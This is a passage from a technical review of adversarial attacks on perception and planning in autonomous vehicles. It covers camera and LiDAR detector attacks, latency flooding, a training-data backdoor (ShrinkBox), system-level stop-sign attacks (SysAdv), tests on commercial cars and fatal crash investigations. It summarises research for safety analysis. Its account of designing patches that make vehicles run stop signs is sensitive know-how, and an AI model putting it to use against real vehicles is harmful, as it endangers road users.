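In one set of LiDAR tests, the hard confidence threshold explained only a small part of the damage, though it does turn some small drops in confidence into misses. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful if the detector misclassified the object or its confidence fell below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.25 increased the average success rate of their strongest attack only from 70.2% to 74.2%, so most of the affected objects were not borderline cases.

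### What attackers try to achieve

Early physical attacks that hid objects from detectors concentrated on stop signs and people. Researchers covered stop signs with stickers and posters, and in 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a printed patch could hide people from a surveillance detector. Others put similar patterns on clothing. An attacker who can edit the image directly has a much easier task. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes a method that keeps changing pixels until the attack works or reaches a distortion limit, and reports success rates of up to 100% on COCO.

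**Appearing attacks** raise the scores of boxes on empty background. One candidate above the threshold is enough to create a phantom, whereas a hiding attack must suppress every candidate on its target. The Daedalus attack also shrinks the phantom boxes so that they barely overlap, which prevents NMS from merging them. A fall in mAP can understate the effect of appearing attacks, because phantoms that score lower than the real objects hardly change mAP but can still make a vehicle brake.

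An attacker can make the detector misclassify an object by raising the score of a wrong class while leaving the box in place. A braking rule that treats all obstacles alike would still work, but if the detector reports a stop sign as a different sign, the vehicle no longer receives the instruction to stop. Some defences check for implausible combinations of objects in a scene. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that evade these checks by choosing wrong labels that are plausible together.

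An attack can **misplace** an object by shrinking its box, which can make the object seem farther away. *ShrinkBox* (2025) does this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants by tampering with training data. With 4% of the training data altered, a trigger in the image made YOLOv9m shrink its boxes with a 96% success rate. The average error of a system that estimates distance from the boxes rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, while the detector's mAP hardly fell. The half-metre bound on perception error in the earlier braking example would not hold under this attack.

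Published success rates often combine several of these goals. Wu and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places its box badly. Two attacks with the same rate could therefore have very different effects on a safety layer.

An attacker can also flood the system with surplus boxes so that its answer arrives late. These attacks usually target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes, because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. One of them, Groundswell, increased the number of candidate boxes on a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector then found only 18% of the objects it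 had found before, so this version of the attack also hid objects. A less aggressive version kept 64% of them and raised the processing time to 24.0 milliseconds.

The same survey discusses EVADE, an independent re-test of four published attacks on NMS. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the vehicle runs. Many detectors also limit how many candidates they pass to NMS, which caps the delay an attack can cause.

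Detectors without NMS take the same time however many objects they report, but the tracker still has to match every reported box to an existing track. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) attacked this step on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles. With pixel changes of up to eight levels, detection and tracking together took 1.18 times as long for YOLO26 and 1.47 times as long for YOLOv10 with a common tracker, ByteTrack. Both still processed every frame within the 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, which are much easier to see, YOLOv10 with a slower tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

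Limiting the tracker to five boxes per frame removed most of the delay for YOLO26, but it also discarded a third of the detections in normal use. An attacker who knew about the limit could try to give the phantoms higher scores than the real objects. If this worked, the limit would discard the real objects, and an attack meant to slow the tracker would hide them instead.

### Patches optimised over several detectors

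To make a patch more likely to transfer, an attacker can optimise it against several public models at once. AdvAD, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of losses from different detectors:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\sum_{m} \alpha_m L_m(p)$$

$L_m$ is the loss on detector *m*, and $\alpha_m$ is its weight, which changes during the search to stop one detector from dominating. Each loss combines the average object confidence with a classification term, and a further penalty keeps the patch smooth. The method simulates changes in angle, scale and colour, and randomly blanks out parts of the patch so that its effect doesn't depend on one small area.

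Zhu and colleagues developed the patches on a set of pedestrian photographs and tested them on COCO, placing a patch at the centre of each object. The table gives the mAP of three detectors under patches optimised against different pairs of them. These scores use a single, lenient IoU threshold of 0.45, so they aren't comparable to the usual COCO scores. A plain grey patch is the control, because any patch hides part of the object.

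| Patch optimised against | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain grey) | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (unseen) |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (unseen) | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 (unseen) | 28.30 | 29.03 |

Compared with the grey patch, patches optimised without a given detector lowered that detector's score by 28% for Faster R-CNN, 44% for SSD and 52% for YOLOv5. The patches transferred substantially, but the test covered only three detectors, all fairly old. YOLOv5 even scored lower against the patch optimised without it than against the one optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD.

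Optimising over two detectors seems to help. An earlier patch developed on YOLOv5 alone left SSD with an mAP of 37.47, compared with 32.08 for AdvAD. The adaptive weights contribute very little, since removing them raised the three scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Removing the classification term made the attack stronger against SSD and YOLOv5 but weaker against Faster R-CNN.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the patches on trucks in a driving simulator and printed them for use in real scenes. They show examples of missed vehicles and people but give no success rates, so the size of the effect outside digital images is unclear.

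### Attacks on transformer attention

Detection transformers rely on attention to combine information from different parts of an image. For each position, the network calculates weights that determine how much every other position contributes. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., 2026) attacks these weights directly.

The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and finds the positions inside detected objects. For those positions, it sets a target of corrupted attention weights, for instance weights that spread attention equally over the whole image. It then searches for small pixel changes that push the real weights towards the corrupted ones, using a loss that doesn't include the detector's output.

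The attack reduced the COCO mAP of DETR-R50, a standard detection transformer, from 42.1 to 0.97 in at most ten steps, with changes of no more than eight levels. Random changes of the same size reduced it only to 39.9. The best earlier attack under the same limits, AFOG, reduced it to 4.1. Reversing the order of the weights, shuffling them or moving the largest one to the least relevant position also brought the score below 3.

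The attack worked on DINO, a newer family of detectors in which each position draws on only a few sampled points. One DINO model's accuracy fell from 56.8 to 1.44. The largest model Jayasundara and colleagues tested, with over a billion parameters, kept more of its accuracy but still lost 81%, falling from 62.1 to 11.56. They leave the underlying cause to future work. Their attack needs the complete model and control over every pixel, so the results are weak evidence of what a printed patch could do.

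A stronger attack changes how to interpret earlier evidence that transformers are robust. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven detectors with an attack called EBAD, and DETR-R50 lost the least, only 8% of its mAP even when the attacker had access to the model. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack removed about 98% of the same model's score with a smaller pixel budget. DETR-R50 had seemed robust mostly because EBAD was a weak attack on this kind of detector.

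### Old and new LiDAR detectors

Attacks on LiDAR detectors change 3D points instead of pixels. Chandorkar and colleagues compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. The first of each pair groups the points into vertical pillars, and the second into small 3D cells called voxels. The researchers tested one black-box attack and four white-box attacks, which added, removed or moved points or disrupted the network's internal features.

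The table shows how much average precision the detectors lost to two of these attacks on nuScenes, as a percentage of their score on clean data. "People" covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Cars, points added | Cars, points moved | People, points added | People, points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 36.5% | 23.9% |
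| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 54.8% | 38.9% |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 21.9% | 85.8% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 31.8% | 81.5% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors. Their results support this in that neither newer model is consistently more robust than the older one of its type. How a detector groups the points matters more than its age. Pillar detectors lose a smaller share of their score when an attack moves points, and for cars, voxel detectors lose a smaller share when it adds them. Because these percentages are relative to each detector's score before the attack, a newer detector that starts much higher may still be more accurate afterward.

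Most of the additional errors were misses. FocalFormer3D missed many more objects when points moved, even though it has a component designed to recover objects that are easy to overlook. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism spreads the disturbance from distant points to real objects, and that detectors memorise typical point patterns instead of learning an object's general shape. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiments don't test either one separately.

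Objects within 20 metres of the sensor were about as vulnerable to moved points as those farther away, even though nearby objects reflect many more laser pulses. A denser sensor didn't help either. On the Waymo dataset, whose LiDAR has 64 beams compared with 32 for nuScenes, moving points reduced the two voxel detectors' average precision for cars by around 90%. For objects the detectors still found, the attacks disturbed the estimated orientation more than the size or position, which could mislead a planner about where a vehicle is heading.

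The black-box attack was far weaker, lowering average precision on nuScenes by at most 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues take this as evidence of strong robustness to black-box attacks, but they tested only one. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples did transfer between LiDAR detectors.

### How far attacks transfer to unseen models

The broadest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested EBAD using each of seven camera detectors as the attacker's model and each as the victim. The victim's mAP fell by an average of 22% when the two were the same and 7% when they differed, which is not much more than the roughly 4% drop that random noise caused in a related test. A detector's vulnerability to attacks built on its own model also didn't predict its vulnerability to attacks built on others. A small version of YOLOv3 had the largest drop of any detector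 when the attacker used the same model (43%), but the smallest average drop when the attacker used a different one (4%).

Attacks transferred better when they were optimised against more detectors. Images that Nguyen and colleagues optimised against two detectors lowered the mAP of DETR, which was not one of the two, by 17%. Images optimised against four lowered it by 25%. Newer detectors were more robust. One version of Grounding DINO, which learns from text as well as images, lost only 6% to the four-detector attack. DETR's white-box result is a reason for caution, because a stronger attack might also transfer better.

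Attacks generally transfer best between similar designs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) measured the victim's loss of average precision as a percentage of the loss on the attacker's own model. For PGD attacks on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, this figure was between 94% and 109% among four versions of DETR. It was 55% from DETR-R50 to Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different architecture. The same transfer reached 78% on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, so results from everyday photographs may understate the risk to vehicles.

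Nazeri and colleagues found that the one-step FGSM attack had a higher transfer rate to Faster R-CNN than PGD did, at 67%, and suggest that simple attacks may have advantages against unknown models. PGD is still the more harmful attack, because a transfer rate is a share of the original damage and FGSM did less damage originally. FGSM lowered DETR-R50's average precision by 12.7 points, compared with 32.5 for PGD. The implied loss for Faster R-CNN is about 8.5 points from FGSM and 17.8 from PGD.

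Attention attacks also transfer partially between models. Images that Jayasundara and colleagues designed to attack DETR-R50 lowered a DINO model's score from 49.2 to 12.19, while attacking the DINO model directly lowered it to 4.18.

Patches can transfer to detectors they were not designed to attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for image classifiers lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding natural image noise lowered it further to 20.89, although noise alone also does some damage. Patches designed to hide pedestrians transferred between YOLO versions, and in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026).

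Limited transfer protects a system only if the attacker can't obtain its model. Many YOLO models are free to download, and a manufacturer that uses one with few changes gives the attacker close to white-box access. Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining several different detectors, since an attack on one is often weaker on another. That would help against an attacker who targets a single model, but AdvAD can include all of the combined detectors in its search. When Zhu and colleagues optimised one patch against all three of their detectors, YOLOv5 scored 22.91, Faster R-CNN 29.40 and SSD 30.65, each far below its score with a plain grey patch.

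## When missed detections become a collision

If a car's detector misses a stop sign for a fifth of a second, the car will usually still stop, because the tracker keeps the sign in memory and the car still has room to brake. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to cause enough consecutive misses on the right stretch of road. An attack's component-level success, the share of frames or objects on which it fools the detector alone, therefore differs from its system-level success, the share of runs in which it changes what the whole vehicle does.

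Researchers have mostly reported the component-level figure. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that followed an attack through to a vehicle failure. Their search returned 9,748 papers, of which they kept 21. Because they also filtered by publication venue, these numbers are only a rough measure of the field, but such studies are clearly a small minority.

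### How tracking and braking distance filter errors

A typical tracker adds an object to its list after *H* detections in a row and deletes it after *R* misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving platform, and *H* = 4 and *R* = 40 for a tracker from the research literature. At 20 frames per second, Apollo keeps an undetected object for 0.3 seconds and the other tracker keeps it for 2 seconds. If an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 60% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance that it misses the sign in six given frames in a row is 4.7%. For 40 frames, the chance is about one in a billion.

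The same rules filter out brief phantoms. If a phantom has a 10% chance of appearing in each frame, again independently, the chance that it appears in four given consecutive frames is one in 10,000.

To make a car run a stop sign, an attack must hide the sign while the car still has room to stop. With braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. Once the car is closer than this, it can't stop at the line even if the detector sees the sign. Misses at very long range don't matter either, because the detector wouldn't have found an unaltered sign there. The attack has to work between these two distances, in what Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range.

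A long tracker memory makes the attack much harder. With *R* = 40, the tracker keeps an undetected sign on its list for 2 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph covers 31 metres. A sign that enters the list within 51 metres is therefore still there at the 20-metre braking point, even if the detector misses it in every later frame. The attacker then has to prevent the four consecutive detections that would put the sign on the list.

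### Stop-sign attacks that caused no violations

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on four detectors, choosing the most effective known attack for each. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. From the footage, they measured a detection rate for each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop-sign detections at random to match those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. They ran each combination ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

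The attacks' component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. But none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at any of the three speeds, excluding cases where the detector was too weak for the car to stop even at an unaltered sign.

The 71.2% figure, for the RP2 attack on the old detector YOLOv2, overstates the patch's effect. It is an unweighted average over the nine bands, and YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine bands therefore counted as near-total successes although there were no detections for the patch to prevent. An unaltered sign would score 66.4% by the same calculation. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

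Other attacks hid the sign, but mostly while the car was still too far away to need to brake. One of them, SIB, had an average success rate of 53.1% on YOLOv3. At 30 mph the braking point is about 15 metres from the line, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of six in a row at that distance is less than one in a million, so the tracker still had the sign on its list when the car needed to brake.

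### SysAdv, an attack designed around the vehicle

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks choose their training images, and called the result SysAdv. The earlier attacks optimised a patch over a range of apparent sign sizes, giving each size equal weight. But a car doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign of real width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with size $s = fL/D$, where *f* is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at a constant speed *v* and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of size is

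$$\frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. An approaching car spends twice as many frames in the 25–50 pixel range as in the 50–100 range, because it has twice as far to drive. Weighting all sizes equally gives the 25–50 range half as much training as the 50–100 range. SysAdv instead samples each size $s$ in proportion to $1/s^2$.

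SysAdv also trains the patch only on sign sizes in the system-critical range, so it doesn't have to work at sizes where hiding the sign wouldn't help the attack. In a separate simulated test of RP2, a patch optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 1.0% for a patch optimised for 30 to 416 pixels.

The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the printed sign with no patch, with an attack called FTE, and with the SysAdv version of FTE.

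| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the stop sign. The SysAdv patch hid the sign in nearly every frame up to that point, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs. At 30 mph, the detector had another five metres to find the sign, and the car ran it in eight of ten runs. At 25 mph, the car always stopped because the patch was weak between 10 and 15 metres. After Wang and colleagues added a penalty that smoothed the pattern, the car ran the sign once in ten runs. Driving slowly is a defence against this kind of attack because the patch then has to work at close range.

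SysAdv raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 72% across six combinations of detector and speed. The new size weighting alone raised it to 20%, and the restricted range alone raised it to 28%.

The original attacks sometimes succeeded, however. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for SysAdv. The original attack succeeded only when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s². The car then needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the original patch already hid the sign almost completely. A wet road would also require the car to start braking farther from the sign.

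They also simulated pedestrians wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs and the SysAdv version in 82%. The results don't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so weak detectors may have caused some of these collisions. Even so, the stop-sign result doesn't show that older attacks are harmless.

All of these tests used white-box attacks, and the violations occurred only in simulation. Deleting detections independently in each frame is also unrealistic. If a real patch tends to work for half a second and then fail for half a second, long runs of misses would be more common than in the simulation, and a mediocre attack could be more effective than these results suggest.

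### Tests on commercial cars

Several members of the same team later tested attacks on commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised hiding patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

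Three attacks, two models to optimise them on and five pairings of car and sign type gave 30 combinations. Twenty-eight had no effect in any of three attempts. The other two, both using the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Three attempts can't rule out an attack that works only sometimes. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail all three attempts one time in eight. The researchers also judged success by whether the sign appeared on the dashboard, which doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

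The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure at 5 mph, and the low speed probably favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so its detector has many more chances to make a correct detection despite the patch.

#### Signs that stay in memory

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues placed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its location, a design the researchers call spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

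Memory can't fully explain this, though. None of the attacks worked on the fourth car either, even though it no longer stored the sign after 20 seconds. Its detector may have differed enough from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN that the patches didn't transfer.

With a memory of this kind, a single detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack, and a single false detection is enough for an appearing attack to succeed. Suppose the car has *n* independent opportunities to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability *p*. Then

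$$P(\text{hiding succeeds}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appearing succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *n* = 20, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each opportunity succeeds overall only 12% of the time, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. An appearing attack succeeds overall about 88% of the time, even if its per-frame success rate is only 10%, one-ninth that of the hiding attack.

Real frames are not independent. Consecutive frames show the scene in almost the same light and from almost the same angle and distance, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. If all 20 outcomes were always identical, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Wang and colleagues account for this dependence by grouping frames into segments of up to a second, and they treat two to five segments as realistic for normal driving. With five segments, the hiding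 attack succeeds 59% of the time and the appearing attack 41%.

The value of *p* also changes as the car approaches, so an average can be misleading. If a patch works 99% of the time in each of four segments and 5% of the time in the fifth, its average is 80%, but it hides the sign from the memory only 4.8% of the time. The general formula multiplies the success rates of the segments, so one weak segment is enough to make the whole attack unlikely to succeed.

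Wang and colleagues applied this formula to attacks with full access to the research models. RP2's success rate fell from an average of 56.8% per frame to 6.6% overall, and SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The appearing version of SIB succeeded only about a third as often as the hiding version per frame, but its success rate rose to 87.6% overall.

This kind of memory suits signs because they don't move. A pedestrian may walk on, so a car can't keep braking for the person's last known position until it has passed that spot. The commercial results are therefore much weaker evidence about attacks that hide people or vehicles. In a safety layer, a long memory could also let one phantom obstacle keep the vehicle stationary.

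### Closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving models

An attacker can optimise a patch to change an end-to-end driving model's planned path or control commands directly, without going through a list of objects. In a closed-loop test, each decision affects what the car sees next, so small errors can either be corrected or build up.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on three published, unmodified driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's neural network but nothing about the rules and controllers around it. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, though the researchers made the attack easier by switching off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches.

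Patches designed to steer the car misled the networks but did not change the vehicles' course. Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, have rules that override the planned direction if it differs too much from the GPS route. When Wong and colleagues disabled TCP's rules, the car left its lane. NEAT followed the road even without its rules, probably because of how its controller smooths steering commands. The GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But a GPS route does not show whether the road ahead is clear, so these rules could not correct an unnecessary stop.

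In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two CARLA agents that use LiDAR as well as cameras. They simulated three attacks on the cameras alone: blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

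Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one frame in eleven, about twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which is the score for a completed route with two vehicle collisions. The undisturbed LiDAR data did not prevent this, presumably because the same network processes both the camera and LiDAR data.

These results come from a single 1,130-metre route and are too erratic to show how often an attack would cause a crash. Medium-strength interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced its score to 21.6. Interfuser lost less than Transfuser overall, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its built-in safety controller. That controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack, and several attacked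 runs scored higher than the normal one.

The target of an attack can matter more than its strength. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and drive the best one, with no safety filter afterwards. Their attack, DERAIL, changes each front-camera pixel by at most eight levels out of 255 to make the planner favour paths that surge forward, drift sideways or brake abruptly. It raised collision rates from 1–11% to 26–51%. An attack with the same pixel limit that tried only to distort the network's internal image features left one planner, DiffusionDrive, with a collision rate of 1%.

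A single patch pasted onto nearby vehicles in the images had a smaller effect. The collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3% to 10.7% for another planner, GTRS-DP. Even here, the usual measure, attack success rate, was misleading, because a patch of random noise scored 45% on DiffusionDrive while raising its collision rate by less than one percentage point. The benchmark, NAVSIM, checks each planned path against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so this was not a true closed-loop test.

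Evidence from physical vehicles is still limited. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), learned planners ran on a full-size Audi Q8 but did not control it. The attack bypassed the detector and changed the planners' numerical input, which includes the positions of nearby objects. No number changed by more than 0.05, which is 5 centimetres for a position in metres, yet the end of the predicted path moved by up to about 8 metres. A tight bound on perception error would therefore be little help to a planner like this, whereas the braking rule described earlier would brake only 5 centimetres late.

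*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports closed-loop tests on real hardware, using small robot cars driving at 1 to 2 m/s. Fake lane lines from a projector changed the cars' steering, but the cars used a simple road-following network with no object detector.

### Was the danger overstated?

The stop-sign and commercial tests show that the per-frame success rates of 50% to 90% in earlier work gave a false impression of how often cars would run signs. However, attackers may be able to do more than those tests suggest, because the attacks tested were not designed for a complete vehicle. With similar resources, SysAdv and DERAIL both did far more damage than earlier attacks because they were designed for a more relevant goal.

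An attack on the vehicle's behaviour works only if the attacker knows enough about the vehicle. In CARLA, the attacker optimised the steering patches against the planned path, but they still failed because the attacker's calculation left out the GPS rules. SysAdv needed the detector's weights and an estimate of the braking distance. For a commercial car, the braking distance is easy to measure, but the weights are not public.

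The commercial tests don't show whether SysAdv would work without those weights. Wang and colleagues excluded it because they included only attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. Researchers have therefore tested the best-designed attack only in simulation, while using older attacks in their tests on real cars.

A low average attack success rate across car models also doesn't make a vulnerable model any safer. Two patches fooled the same car in all six attempts, and a patch on a stop sign would affect every car of that model that drives past.

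## Rare and unfamiliar inputs without an attacker

A detector can fail without an attacker when the road presents a scene that its training images covered thinly or not at all. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use natural distribution shift. It affects the object list in several ways:

- Fog, glare and darkness degrade the image, which can lower confidence scores and push distant objects below the threshold.
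- A familiar object appears in an unusual pose or place, such as a semitrailer seen side-on across a main road.
- An object belongs to no class on the training list, for example a mattress or a fallen load.
- The detector finds an object but keeps changing its label from frame to frame.

These problems can occur together. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

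### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
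| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash but never predicted that she would walk across the road. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no speed or direction for her. It also assigned goals by class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The software could predict that an object labelled "pedestrian" would cross away from a crosswalk, but it never gave her that label.

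The car still had room to stop when the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The collision point was about 48 metres ahead, and the car needed about 42 metres to stop, braking at up to 7 m/s² after a 1.4-second build-up.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that, it began to slow only gradually, because it was programmed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down until about a second before impact while her phone streamed a television show.

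The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this kind of hazard falls under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

A rule to brake for obstacles straight ahead would have helped little, because the pedestrian entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact. A safety layer would have needed her velocity to brake in time, and a tracker that ignored labels could have supplied it.

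### Crossing trailers and stopped cars

In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove under the side of a semitrailer at 69 mph (111 km/h) in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. According to Tesla's account in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the camera software did not consistently detect or track the truck as it crossed, and no camera detection matched the radar data. Emergency braking did not activate because it required a match between the two sensors.

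Lorries are common in driving data, though presumably they are seen more often from behind than from the side. Tesla told investigators that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification, and that it had not designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. A similar fatal crash had occurred in Williston, Florida, nearly three years earlier.

Requiring agreement between sensors reduces false alarms but increases missed obstacles. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, with independent errors. Requiring both to report an obstacle would cut false alarms to 0.01% of empty scenes but detect only 81% of obstacles.

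NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a March 2024 crash in Philadelphia in which Ford's system may have made the same trade-off. A Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 72 mph at night, and two people died. The camera system detected no threat. The combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. The NTSB thinks that this detection probably came from radar alone, and that the system may have treated radar as insufficient because a false alarm would cause hard braking.

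By then the car was only about 13 metres away, so braking would have made little difference. The more important failure was the lack of earlier detection. The road's shape allowed about five seconds of clear view, although a car that swerved out of the lane may have blocked part of it. The driver was also drunk and speeding through a 45 mph work zone, so the perception failure was only one of several causes.

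*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the car did not detect a truck, a semitrailer or a crash attenuator (a roadside device that absorbs impacts) in its path. The fourth was the Tempe crash. Four crashes are too few to estimate how often missed detections cause fatal accidents, but they show that cars miss large, solid obstacles outside the laboratory.

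### Recent investigations and recalls

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, is the clearest recent case of a perception problem. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The true number may be higher because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for such crashes. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

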